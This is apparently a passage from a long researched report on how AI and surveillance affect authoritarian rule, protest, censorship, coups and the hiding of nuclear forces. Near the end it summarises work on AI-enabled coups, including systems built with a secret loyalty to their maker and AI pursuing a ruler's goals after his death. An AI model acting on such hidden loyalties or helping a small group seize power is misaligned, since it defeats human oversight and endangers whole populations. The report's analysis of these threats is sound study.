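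Neither court was deciding whether the government may use AI to analyse data it has bought about Americans. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group that backed Anthropic in court, welcomed the California ruling but argued that people's privacy should not depend on private negotiations between a company and the military. It wants Congress to set the limits. That approach seems right whichever side wins, because the department can use another supplier or a model that anyone can download.

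### Whether more data means more noise

Critics have long objected that mass surveillance gives investigators too many false leads, and the NSA's record supports them. In 2014 an official US oversight board reviewed the agency's bulk collection of phone records and found no terrorist threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation. The board judged a different programme, which targeted particular foreigners, to be valuable.

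Base rates explain much of this, as in the earlier example of a city with ten wanted people. If 1,000 people in a population of 13 million are planning violence, a system that flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else will produce 900 true alerts and about 130,000 false ones.

Language models weaken the objection because they can do both the first and second readings. If a model read all the flagged files, dismissed 95% of the false alerts and wrongly dismissed 10% of the true ones, officers would have about 7,300 files left instead of 131,000, and 11% of those would be true alerts, up from less than 1%. Even at $4 a file, this would cost just over $500,000. In the Hacker News experiment, the models' reading and checking raised recall tenfold at the same precision, which suggests that such gains are possible. But matching two accounts is easier than predicting a crime, because both accounts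 contain evidence of who wrote them, while the file of someone planning an attack may contain no sign of the plan.

Little is known about how well the systems now in use perform. NIST tests face recognition, but software that flags suspicious people has no equivalent test, and the agencies that run it rarely publish their errors. Vendors also exaggerate how well their products work. Human Rights Watch found that many, and perhaps most, of the behaviours the platform in Xinjiang flagged had no clear connection with terrorism, although Chinese officials boasted of its precision.

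The objection also assumes that a government wants to avoid false alarms. According to a leaked police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the IJOP flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's name for the detention camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

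## Whether surveillance technology suppresses protest

A system that is bad at finding terrorists can still help keep a government in power if it frightens people out of protesting or lets the police arrest organisers in time. Most research on whether this happens comes from China, where local governments bought the technology at different times, so researchers can compare them. Face recognition has probably made protest somewhat rarer there, at least in places that also have many cameras. Nobody knows by how much, partly because protests and political arrests in China are hard to count.

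### How surveillance could reduce dissent

Surveillance and control of the internet could reduce dissent in at least four ways:

- People who expect a camera to identify them may stay at home.
- Police may learn who is organising a protest and arrest them before it starts. Minxin Pei, a political scientist, calls this "preventive repression" in an interview with Cheung (2024).
- A government can stop people from coordinating by deleting their posts or shutting down the internet.
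- It can aim punishments and favours at particular people instead of whole towns.

Targeted punishment doesn't require AI. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office, and gave officials a simple program to look them up. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) cites research which found that these voters' earnings then fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points.

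If surveillance deters people from protesting, protests and arrests should both fall, but if it leads the police to organisers, arrests should rise at first while protests fall. A rise in arrests alone therefore can't show whether surveillance is reducing protest.

### What Chinese police bought after unrest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed attempt to measure how surveillance technology affects protest. It uses 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world. Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests. The rest were public demands and threats, such as threatening to start a boycott.

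They then searched almost 3 million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 for deals with face recognition companies and found 28,023 that the police and other security agencies had signed. In one, from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

When unrest in a prefecture (a city and its surrounding counties) rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 incidents, security agencies signed about 0.7 more AI contracts in the next quarter. That is a rise of 0.20 standard deviations, against an average of 1.7 contracts per prefecture each quarter. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police forces were hiring fewer people, and more of their recruits had desk jobs.

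### Using the weather to test the effect

It is much harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so a restless city might have both more AI and more protests even if the AI was effective. For this reason Beraja and colleagues write that they "cannot directly estimate the effect" of the purchases on later unrest. They used the weather to test it indirectly:

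1. Software searched 18 daily weather measurements for combinations that predicted unrest, taking account of whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Thunder featured in the strongest predictors.
2. For each prefecture and quarter, the researchers added up how much unrest these conditions predicted.
3. They checked whether the same conditions produced less unrest in places where the police had already bought more AI.

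In simplified form, they estimated

unrest = *a* × weather + *b* × AI + *c* × (weather × AI) + other factors

where "weather" means the predicted unrest from step 2 and the first three quantities are in standard deviations. They found that *a* was 0.92 and *c* was −0.23. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest therefore raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations, or about 17 incidents a quarter. With one standard deviation more AI, the increase was 0.69, or about 13 incidents. The extra AI had removed a quarter of the weather's effect.

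When the researchers measured AI and cameras together, a similar increase reduced an effect of 0.91 by 0.57, or more than half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools. This makes it less likely that the result only reflects better government or enthusiasm for new technology in some prefectures.

### How far to trust the result

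The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no reduction in the weather's effect to a reduction of about half. It also shows only that unrest became less sensitive to the weather, not that total unrest fell. In quarters with average weather, prefectures with more AI had about as much unrest as the others. Police buy AI in places prone to unrest, so this comparison may hide a real benefit to them, and nobody can say how many protests the technology prevented.

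Weather was a useful predictor of unrest in China only when combined with unrest elsewhere in the country, so the test partly measures which prefectures joined in when others were protesting. Prefectures with more police AI might have stayed quiet for another reason, such as officers visiting known troublemakers before a sensitive anniversary. Beraja and colleagues checked several other explanations, including earlier unrest, police hiring and local leaders' career prospects, and none explained the result, but they could not check every kind of policing.

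The unrest figures also depend on what journalists report. If police forces that buy AI also get better at keeping protests out of the news, recorded unrest will fall more than actual unrest. The researchers reply that they found similar patterns for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive censors find them. They also say their counts were close to those from Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster. This makes hidden protests a less likely explanation but doesn't rule them out.

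Contracts are an imperfect measure of surveillance too. ChinaFile, which analysed tens of thousands of Chinese procurement notices, warns that what officials buy does not reliably show what they install or how well they use it. This matters less for the main finding, because random errors of this kind usually make an effect look smaller than it is.

There is stronger evidence that the contracts helped the companies that won them. A company that won its first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49% according to MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. These companies also became three times as likely to start exporting.

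The paper's title refers to this loop, in which unrest leads the police to buy AI, and police money and data help companies improve it. The loop may be weaker than the title suggests, because the count of new products includes major upgrades and the researchers describe most of the products as small inventions. They also don't claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

### Arrests and protests

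Newer evidence on cameras agrees with the weather test. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more face recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Cameras alone made no reliable difference to a city's total number of protests. They reduced protests only within about 200 metres, and some of those protests may have moved a few streets away.

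The data on protest are much richer than in *AI-tocracy*, but the citywide result is a correlation. That result fits the idea that face recognition helps the police find organisers, while a camera mostly leads people to gather somewhere else.

Xu measured arrests and spending to study China's Golden Shield, a national programme whose first phase included police databases, internet monitoring and identity checks at hotels and stations. If someone on a blacklist booked a train to Beijing to complain to the central government, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. Spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose by 3.6% to 11.6% more in areas that had finished the first phase by 2005 than in other areas.

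The second phase added street cameras, which 660 pilot counties and districts had installed by 2012. The average county detained 0.13 political prisoners a year, or about one every eight years, according to human rights groups' lists. The pilot counties detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than the others, which nearly doubled the rate.

Xu's explanation is that a government that can't tell committed opponents from mildly unhappy citizens has to win everyone's goodwill with welfare and public services. Once it can identify the opponents, jailing them is cheaper. Welfare spending did grow more slowly in places with the new systems, as this theory predicts.

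Some of Xu's other results are harder to explain this way. Grain output in the camera counties was nearly 5% lower than the comparison implied. He treats farm output as a sign of government investment, but these counties may just have been urbanizing faster, which could also have affected their policing.

Xu found that cameras led to more arrests, while the newer studies found that cameras alone did not reduce protest across a city. Both findings could be true, because many Chinese protests are about unpaid wages or lost land, and the protesters may never have been on a list of activists. Jailing a few dissidents would do little to stop these protests. The gap in arrests had also closed by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest or that dissidents had learned to hide, but he can't tell which from his data.

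*The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu, 2020) reports a survey experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Both digital and in-person surveillance made students less willing to take part in civic life, but digital surveillance did less harm to their trust in other people and in the government. Digital surveillance may therefore reduce support for a government less than using informers does. Surveillance's deterrent effect can wear off, though. In two Chinese pilot projects, people became more compliant when surveillance was new, then grew used to it, and reinforcing the surveillance did not restore the effect.

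### Internet access and state violence

A government that watches people through the internet loses information when it cuts off their access. In *Repression Technology*, Anita Gohdes (2020) studied records of more than 60,000 killings in Syria's civil war. Where people had better internet access, the government's killings were more often aimed at particular individuals and less often indiscriminate. This fits Xu's argument that better information makes repression more selective, although in a war the areas with poor access also differ in other ways, such as which side controls them.

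Shutdowns can also fail to stop a protest. Hosni Mubarak's government in Egypt cut off the internet and mobile phones on 28 January 2011, in the first days of the uprising against it. Navid Hassanpour (2014) argued in *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest* that the shutdown helped spread the protests across Cairo, because people who could no longer follow events from home went out to look for news and met their neighbours. Mubarak resigned two weeks later.

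### How automated censorship works

Deleting selected posts is less disruptive than a shutdown. On a typical Chinese platform, software checks each new post against a list of forbidden words and compares pictures with banned ones. It then publishes the post, blocks it or holds it for a person to read. Human censors also remove posts after publication, usually within a day.

For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts downloaded posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese sites soon after publication and later checked which had disappeared. Censors had removed about 13%. Posts that criticised the government were no more likely to be removed than posts that supported it. The censors concentrated on posts about events that could bring crowds onto the streets, and removed many of these even when they supported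 the government.

The three researchers then wrote 1,200 posts of their own and submitted them to 100 sites. Their 2014 results confirmed the pattern and showed that the filtering software was crude. About two thirds of the sites automatically held some posts for review, but the keyword filters often caught posts in favour of the government, so people had to correct the software's mistakes.

Later work disputes how tolerant the censors were. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky argued in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (2019) that much of the surviving criticism concerned policies the government had asked for comments on. The original posts also date from 2011, before Xi Jinping came to power and tightened control of the internet.

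Language models don't depend on keywords, so they could make the filters less crude. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported on a leaked set of 133,000 examples that seemed to be for training a model to flag sensitive Chinese posts. They included a complaint about corrupt local police, the kind of criticism that King, Pan and Roberts had found censors leaving alone. Nobody has established who built the system or whether it was used.

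Chatbots are themselves subject to censorship. Under a Chinese technical standard from 2024, companies must test their models on at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of questions that it should answer, some of them about politics, so a company can't pass by blocking all political questions.

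In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) tested models on 145 political questions. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models also refused more often than the others when the questions were in English, which suggests that the companies' deliberate adjustments matter more than gaps in the Chinese training text. The Chinese models gave more inaccurate answers as well. Users can see that a refusal leaves something out, but they may not notice when a fluent answer omits important facts. Newer models may behave differently.

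None of these studies shows that censorship reduces protest. Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu (2024) found in *Social Media and Collective Action in China* that Weibo helped protests and strikes spread between cities despite its censors. The censors may have prevented more protests, but they did not stop people from learning about protests elsewhere. Xiao writes in *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* that the government also goes beyond deleting posts, and that people who post unorthodox views may also face attacks in the state media or a visit from the police.

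### Whether exports make buyers more repressive

Chinese companies also sell surveillance technology abroad. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found 1,636 international deals for face recognition between 2008 and 2021. China was the exporter in 250 and the United States in 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were the buyers in 44% of the Chinese deals but 24% of the American ones. These countries showed no similar preference for China's other advanced technologies.

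These governments were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import Chinese face recognition in years when unrest was one standard deviation higher. Mature democracies showed no such pattern. This is good evidence that some governments buy the technology to control their people, but it doesn't show that the technology works.

In autocracies and weak democracies that imported more Chinese face recognition in years of high unrest, elections and media also became less fair. This is only an association across countries. A ruler who has already decided to crush the opposition may both buy cameras and ban rival candidates, and would probably have banned the candidates without the cameras.

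Carter and Carter (2025), in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, come closer to separating the effects of surveillance technology from existing differences between the countries that receive it and those that don't. They studied 153 projects by the Chinese company Huawei, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. For each recipient, they used data from countries without such projects to estimate what would have happened otherwise, choosing the estimate that best matched the recipient's earlier record. After the projects, autocracies increased digital surveillance, internet shutdowns, website filtering and arrests for online posts by more than estimated, but democracies did not.

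This method can't rule out the possibility that a government decided to become more repressive and ordered from Huawei in the same year. The measures of repression are ratings by experts, some of whom could have been influenced by news about Huawei. About 90% of the money went to communications projects, many of them ordinary telephone and internet networks, so the study is better evidence about digital equipment in general than about AI.

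Governments also buy surveillance technology for reasons other than repression. Huawei's projects went mainly to populous, poorer countries that already received Chinese aid. After accounting for such differences, Carter and Carter found that autocracies were no more likely than democracies to get the projects. Credit also influences purchases. Chinese companies supplied all 11 African countries in a survey by Britain's Institute of Development Studies, Nyabiage reported in the *South China Morning Post*. Nigeria alone has invested more than $470 million in surveillance technology, and the loans require governments to buy Chinese technology, according to ADF Magazine, which the US military publishes.

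How a government uses the surveillance technology it buys depends a great deal on who can challenge that government. In Uganda, Huawei engineers reportedly helped the police spy on Bobi Wine, a musician who became the leading opponent of President Yoweri Museveni, although Huawei denied it. Costa Rica was one of Huawei's largest customers in the same period. When its president set up a unit that compiled citizens' confidential data, prosecutors raided his offices in 2020, and he disbanded the unit.

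## What an authoritarian government still needs people for

Surveillance helps a dictator only if someone acts on the information. He also needs soldiers and police who obey, officials who keep the country running, and enough support from generals, party bosses and business owners that they don't replace him. Existing AI can do much of the work of gathering information about his opponents, and face recognition has probably made protest somewhat rarer in China. But AI can do only some of the officials' work and very little of the soldiers', and it can't provide the support of powerful people.

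### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that even the information is less useful than it looks. Software that rates people as political risks needs a threshold for flagging them. If the government sets it low, the police harass many innocent people, who get angry and learn that obedience doesn't protect them. With a high threshold, real opponents escape notice and the ruler feels safer than he is. They call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue that governments swing between the two errors, tightening control at sensitive moments and loosening it abruptly after a backlash.

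Their main example is China's covid policy. A phone app gave each resident a green, yellow or red health code, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel or even leave home. The app sent some people into quarantine by mistake, and they had no workable way to appeal. Officials in Henan province also abused it in June 2022, turning the codes of 1,317 bank customers red, apparently to stop them from travelling to protest about their frozen savings. That November, crowds in many cities protested against the lockdowns, holding up blank sheets of paper, which had no words for censors to delete. On 7 December the government dropped most of the controls, but the police kept detaining some of the protesters.

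This example only partly supports the theory. The protests followed a fire in Urumqi that killed ten people, and many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had trapped the victims. Even a health code that made no mistakes would have kept millions of healthy people at home, because the policy was to confine whole districts. The virus was also spreading too fast to contain, and the lockdowns were hurting the economy. The reversal is good evidence that a government can provoke people by controlling all of them at once, but weaker evidence that the software's errors were to blame.

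A low threshold doesn't always cause a backlash, either. The authorities in Xinjiang began sending people flagged by the IJOP to camps and didn't reverse the policy for years. Those people belonged to minorities with little power over the rest of the country, whereas the covid controls also applied to the ethnic majority in Beijing and Shanghai.

### Whether better accuracy would remove it

Anastasopoulos and Lian say that better AI can't solve the problem, partly because real opponents are so rare that most alarms will be false. Their claim that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic is too strong. In the earlier example of a city of a million with ten wanted people, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce only about ten false alarms, and London's police face-recognition cameras already have a lower rate than that.

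Their argument is more convincing about predicting what people will do, a distinction they draw themselves. A person's messages may hold no sign that he will join a protest next month, perhaps because he doesn't know it yet. People also change their habits once they know what the police look for. They leave their phones at home or invent new slang, so software trained on last year's behaviour becomes less accurate.

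Protests are also hard to predict because people's decisions to join can depend on how many others are already protesting, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In a crowd of 100 people, there might be one who will protest alone, one who will join after seeing one protester, one who will join after seeing two, and so on up to a person who needs to see 99. All 100 end up protesting. But if the person who needed to see one protester needs to see two instead, nobody joins the first protester. The two crowds are almost identical, so even a very accurate survey of their opinions might miss the difference.

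This also gives the police an opportunity, because arresting the right person early would have stopped the larger protest. They would rarely know whom to arrest, but they can watch a crowd form and act before it grows. Better software therefore greatly eases the dilemma for a government that is looking for known people or reacting to events, but it helps far less with identifying future rebels in the whole population.

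### What frightened people hide

A ruler also wants to know how many people secretly oppose him, and repression makes this harder to find out because citizens pretend to be loyal and local officials report whatever will please their superiors. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue that AI can make the problem worse by reinforcing a regime's ideology at the expense of an accurate picture of the country. Software trained on what people dare to say will tend to make them look content. Democracies use biased software too, but their citizens can complain, sue or vote, which makes the errors easier to discover.

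The political scientist Eddie Yang tested a version of this argument using censorship in China. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), he describes a "Digital Dictator's Dilemma": repression makes the training data less informative, which makes the software less accurate. He found that censorship software did lose accuracy as repression increased, and that the loss was greatest in crises. Margaret Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship, explained why to Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* In normal times people censor themselves, so the software is trained on few examples of what it should block. In a crisis they suddenly say what they think, and the software fails to recognise much of it.

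In an earlier paper, *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), Yang and Roberts compared software trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, with software trained on the Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks. They reported that the Baidu version associated democracy with more negative words. If a government used such software to measure public opinion, its own propaganda would partly shape the results.

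Large language models partly solve the training problem, because developers train them on text from around the world. A model trained on Taiwanese newspapers can recognise a criticism that nobody in Beijing has dared to write, and Yang found that data from freer countries improved the censorship software. But recognising a criticism doesn't tell the government how many people silently agree with it. Governments can learn something from behaviour that is harder to fake, such as moving savings abroad, though people do that for many reasons.

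A badly informed dictator may also stay in power and do more damage. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression gives a ruler more to lose if he falls, so he chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones, which makes serious mistakes more likely. The model doesn't depend on AI, but a ruler who mistakes flattering data for facts would also be more likely to make serious mistakes.

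### Officials and rivals inside the regime

AI might reduce a ruler's dependence on subordinates by watching or replacing them, according to *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026), which summarises an article by Gunitsky and Bruce Schneier. China has tried watching officials with a system called Zero Trust, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored.

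This kind of monitoring could also make it harder for civil servants to resist abuses of power. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, points out that they can resist partly because politicians can't see everything their staff do. Software that combines scattered staff records makes it easier to find and punish disloyal civil servants. Both elected leaders and dictators could use it this way.

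Replacing officials is harder, although governments have announced ambitious plans. A Russian minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and in 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates said that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Current language models can draft letters, check applications and summarise reports, so they could do much of this work. Using them would also remove clerks who might leak documents out of conscience. But announcements are poor evidence of how much a government has automated, and people still have to deal with the cases that the software gets wrong.

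Automation also creates a new group of people the ruler must trust. The engineers who maintain his systems can delay an alert or hide a name from a list, and he probably can't tell. Gunitsky compares them to Rome's Praetorian Guard, which protected emperors and sometimes replaced them. When IT workers began to leave Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the government offered them deferments from conscription and cheaper mortgages.

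Most autocracies would have to rent the best AI from abroad, which would also make them dependent on foreign suppliers. In June 2026, a US export-control order barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut them off for everyone until the US lifted the controls on 30 June. An autocracy can avoid such a cutoff by running a downloaded model on its own computers, but it still needs people to operate the system.

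Insiders have historically been a greater danger to dictators than crowds. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means after the Second World War. Other members of the regime removed about two thirds of them, and popular uprisings removed about one in nine. A ruler can use AI to read his generals' messages, but generals who know this may have a stronger reason to act together against him before he moves against them.

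### When soldiers refuse

Lian returned to enforcement in an October 2026 article for the Journal of Democracy, pointing out that "seeing is not enforcing" and that a regime's henchmen can shirk, defect or disobey. Whether they carry out orders can matter a great deal, as Madagascar and Iran show.

In September 2025, young people in Madagascar began protesting against water and electricity cuts. Security forces killed some of them, and the protesters began to demand that President Andry Rajoelina resign. On 11 October, soldiers from CAPSAT, an army corps that handles administrative and technical services, told other troops to refuse orders to shoot and joined the crowds. Rajoelina fled, and the corps took power on 14 October.

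In 2023 the security company Sekoia reported that Madagascar's authorities had used Predator, a program that infects phones, to spy on political targets. Spyware could have helped Rajoelina identify his critics, but it couldn't make soldiers shoot them. The mutiny also began in a corps that does support work, so a ruler who replaced combat troops with machines could still lose power if the people who maintained the machines turned against him.

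Iran's government had far more surveillance and faced a far larger uprising. After the 2022 protests, it installed AI cameras to identify women who broke the headscarf law. Women kept defying it, and in January 2026 millions of people protested in all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that extreme violence, rather than technology, saved the regime. Its forces fired live ammunition, and it brought in foreign Shia militias. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000, while Iran's government admitted to about 3,100.

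The cameras didn't prevent the uprising, but they may have helped the police find people afterwards. Comparing two countries can't isolate the effect of technology, and these two differ in many other ways. Madagascar was a poor, partly free country whose army had already helped to overthrow a president in 2009, whereas Iran's Revolutionary Guards have their own businesses, ideology and reasons to fear a new government. Still, both outcomes are consistent with each government lasting as long as enough armed people obeyed it.

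### What drones and robots can do

Drones already do some police work. Since 2018 police in Chula Vista, California, have sent drones to emergency calls, where they often arrive before any officer. Drones in Shanghai broadcast lockdown orders in 2022, and UN investigators reported in 2025 that Iran used drones to look for women without headscarves. Drones can watch people and relay orders, but officers still make the arrests.

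Robots on the ground have been less useful. New York's police tried a patrol robot in the Times Square subway station for several months from September 2023. It couldn't climb stairs, and officers had to accompany it. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with an explosive carried by a bomb-disposal robot, but an officer controlled the robot remotely. No robot in police service can search a building, arrest a struggling person and guard prisoners without human help.

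Killing is a much easier task for a machine. Drones cause most of the casualties in Ukraine, and in July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured Russian soldiers using only flying drones and ground robots. People operated those machines from a distance. A government willing to kill protesters could use similar machines with a few hundred trusted operators, who would never have to be near the protesters.

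Even partial automation could weaken the check that soldiers provide by refusing orders. Suppose a crackdown fails if any one of 20 commanders refuses to take part, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 obey is about 12% (0.9²⁰). If drones reduce the number of commanders needed to five, it rises to about 59%. Real refusals aren't independent, because soldiers watch what others do, but a government can also more easily select a smaller force for loyalty and pay it well. This is the most worrying way a dictator could use existing technology, and it depends more on cheap drones than on sophisticated AI.

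### AI-enabled coups

More advanced AI could remove the need for willing soldiers altogether. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that it could let a small group or even one person seize power, including in an established democracy. They describe three dangers:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
- The head of an AI company could build systems with a secret loyalty to himself, which the armed forces then buy without knowing.
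- A few people could keep for themselves AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons.

All three require AI "much more advanced" than the systems of April 2025, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. They mean systems that surpass the best human experts in the skills needed to seize power and can control robots that fully replace soldiers. Such robots are what is most obviously missing. Language models are much closer to replacing office staff, and they have improved greatly at programming and hacking since the paper appeared. Developers can also train a model to deceive its users, but Davidson and colleagues considered such deception basic and easy to detect. A secret loyalty would have to survive testing and still guide the system in situations its maker had not foreseen.

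A coup doesn't require a fully automated army. In 1967 just 60 soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin. Small groups can succeed if the rest of the army stays out, so plotters might only need to disable other units' systems or confuse their commanders. AI could plausibly help them do this by hacking, well before robots can replace infantry, although the plotters would still need some armed people.

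Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no one person commands enough of it to stage a coup. They also want AI systems to refuse illegal orders. This would partly replace the check that soldiers' consciences provide today, but the armed forces may be reluctant to let software judge whether an order is legal.

A ruler who no longer needed soldiers would still need workers to produce things he could tax. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) considers a future in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. It treats this future as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. This scenario also assumes AI with human-level general ability.

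### Whether a tyranny could last for ever

The economist Bryan Caplan asked in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) whether the Nazi, Soviet and Maoist regimes ended quickly because such states can't last or because the world was lucky. In a summary on Econlib (2005), he identified succession as the main weakness. Hitler's rule ended in military defeat, but the Soviet Union and China became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died and new leaders took over. A totalitarian state can try to keep its future leaders loyal by isolating them from foreign ideas, but it then risks falling behind freer countries in wealth and weapons.

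Technology could help a regime out of this trap. In a passage he quotes in *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, Caplan's suggestions included genetic testing to exclude people likely to become sceptics. Existing AI could screen officials more crudely, by searching decades of their messages for signs of doubt. Such a search can't detect opinions that a person has not yet formed, so it would probably have missed the most important case, Mikhail Gorbachev. He rose through the Communist Party with the support of Yuri Andropov, a former head of the KGB, and began his most radical reforms only after he had taken power.

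Davidson and colleagues suggest a more complete solution, in which advanced AI systems would go on pursuing a ruler's goals indefinitely, even after his death, so succession would matter much less. Current systems can't govern a country on their own, and people can retrain them or switch them off, so a successor could give them new orders.

Elite splits and foreign rivals are further obstacles. *Stable totalitarianism* lists war, resistance and failed succession as the usual causes of totalitarian collapse. But none of them is certain to end a regime. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice since 1948, despite being far poorer than South Korea, and its nuclear weapons now deter attempts to overthrow it by force. A tyranny can evidently last for generations in one country without AI.

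Caplan was more worried about a single government ruling the whole world, which would have no rivals to fall behind. He put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years, and last for at least a thousand, at 5%. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25% if only one is left. It varies less with cheap genetic screening for personality, from 3% to 10% depending on how far governments control its use. These are guesses, but they imply that the survival of independent states matters far more than genetic screening. Several of those states have nuclear weapons, and a would-be world ruler could not safely conquer them while they could retaliate.

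## Whether AI can find hidden missiles and submarines

Second-strike forces on submarines and trucks are safe only while an enemy can't find them. AI could help an enemy find them because it is good at picking faint patterns out of large amounts of data, and it can already speed up the search for missile sites in satellite photographs. Submarines are much harder to find, and an attacker would have to destroy almost every weapon at nearly the same moment to prevent retaliation. But a government that thinks its hidden weapons are vulnerable may build more of them or prepare to fire them sooner, even if it is wrong.

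### Why governments hide nuclear weapons

A government can protect its missiles by burying them in hardened silos, hiding them, or building more than an enemy can hit. Countries combine these methods differently, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment explained on the podcast 80,000 Hours. The United States has silo-based missiles, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also drive missiles around on large trucks, while Britain relies entirely on submarines.

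Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology is making weapons easier both to destroy and to find. They estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and an 80% chance in 2017. That improvement came from better guidance and fuses, not from AI. Silos can't move and satellites can photograph them, so the improvement makes hiding weapons more important. But they think hiding is failing too, because of "a revolution in remote sensing", as the summary of a talk by Lieber at King's College London puts it.

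### The odds of destroying every launcher

Suppose an attacker destroys each of *n* launchers with probability *p*, and what happens to one launcher doesn't affect the others. Then

average number of survivors = *n* × (1 − *p*)

chance that none survives = *p*^*n*

If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, five survive on average, and the chance that none survives is only about 0.6%. At 99%, one survives on average, and the chance that none survives rises to about 37%. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.9% chance of destroying each one.

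These odds change a great deal if the attacker tracks every launcher in the same way, because the method may then succeed or fail against all of them together. Each case below has the same average of five survivors out of 100:

| How the attack works | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|
| Each launcher has an independent 95% chance of destruction | 0.6% |
| Tracking usually works (90% of the time) and destroys 99% of launchers; otherwise it destroys 59% | 33% |
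| Tracking finds every launcher 95% of the time and otherwise finds none | 95% |

Relying on one method makes complete success much more likely but failure much worse, since in the last case the attacker has a 5% chance of facing all 100 launchers. The attacker would also struggle to estimate its odds beforehand. It could practise tracking in peacetime, but the defender would probably behave differently in a war, and nobody can rehearse an attack on every weapon at once. Defenders can reduce the correlation by keeping several kinds of weapon, since a method that finds trucks won't find submarines.

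According to *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from the Japanese defence research institute NIDS, optimists hold that even a vulnerable arsenal deters attack, because a small chance of retaliation is frightening enough. A single missile submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, Winter-Levy said, though most carry fewer. Five surviving missile trucks are less reassuring, because missile defences that would fail against hundreds of missiles might stop five. A country with a small arsenal therefore has reason to worry about the combination of better tracking and better defences.

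### Tracking missile trucks

To destroy a missile truck, an attacker has to photograph the right area, pick out the truck, tell it from a decoy, keep track of it until the next photograph and hit it before it gets away.

AI helps most with picking out the trucks that carry missiles. Winter-Levy pointed out that the United States probably collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and that China parades its launchers through Beijing, so photographs for training the software are easy to get. In 2017 Richard Marcum and colleagues at the University of Missouri tested software that searched satellite images of south-east China for anti-aircraft missile sites. It cut the time analysts needed from about 60 hours to 42 minutes, with the same accuracy of about 90%. But those sites were fixed and had a distinctive layout, and software can't find a truck in a photograph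 while the truck is inside a tunnel.

A truck can also drive away after a satellite has photographed it. The area in which it might be grows with the square of the time that has passed:

search area = π × (speed × time since last sighting)²

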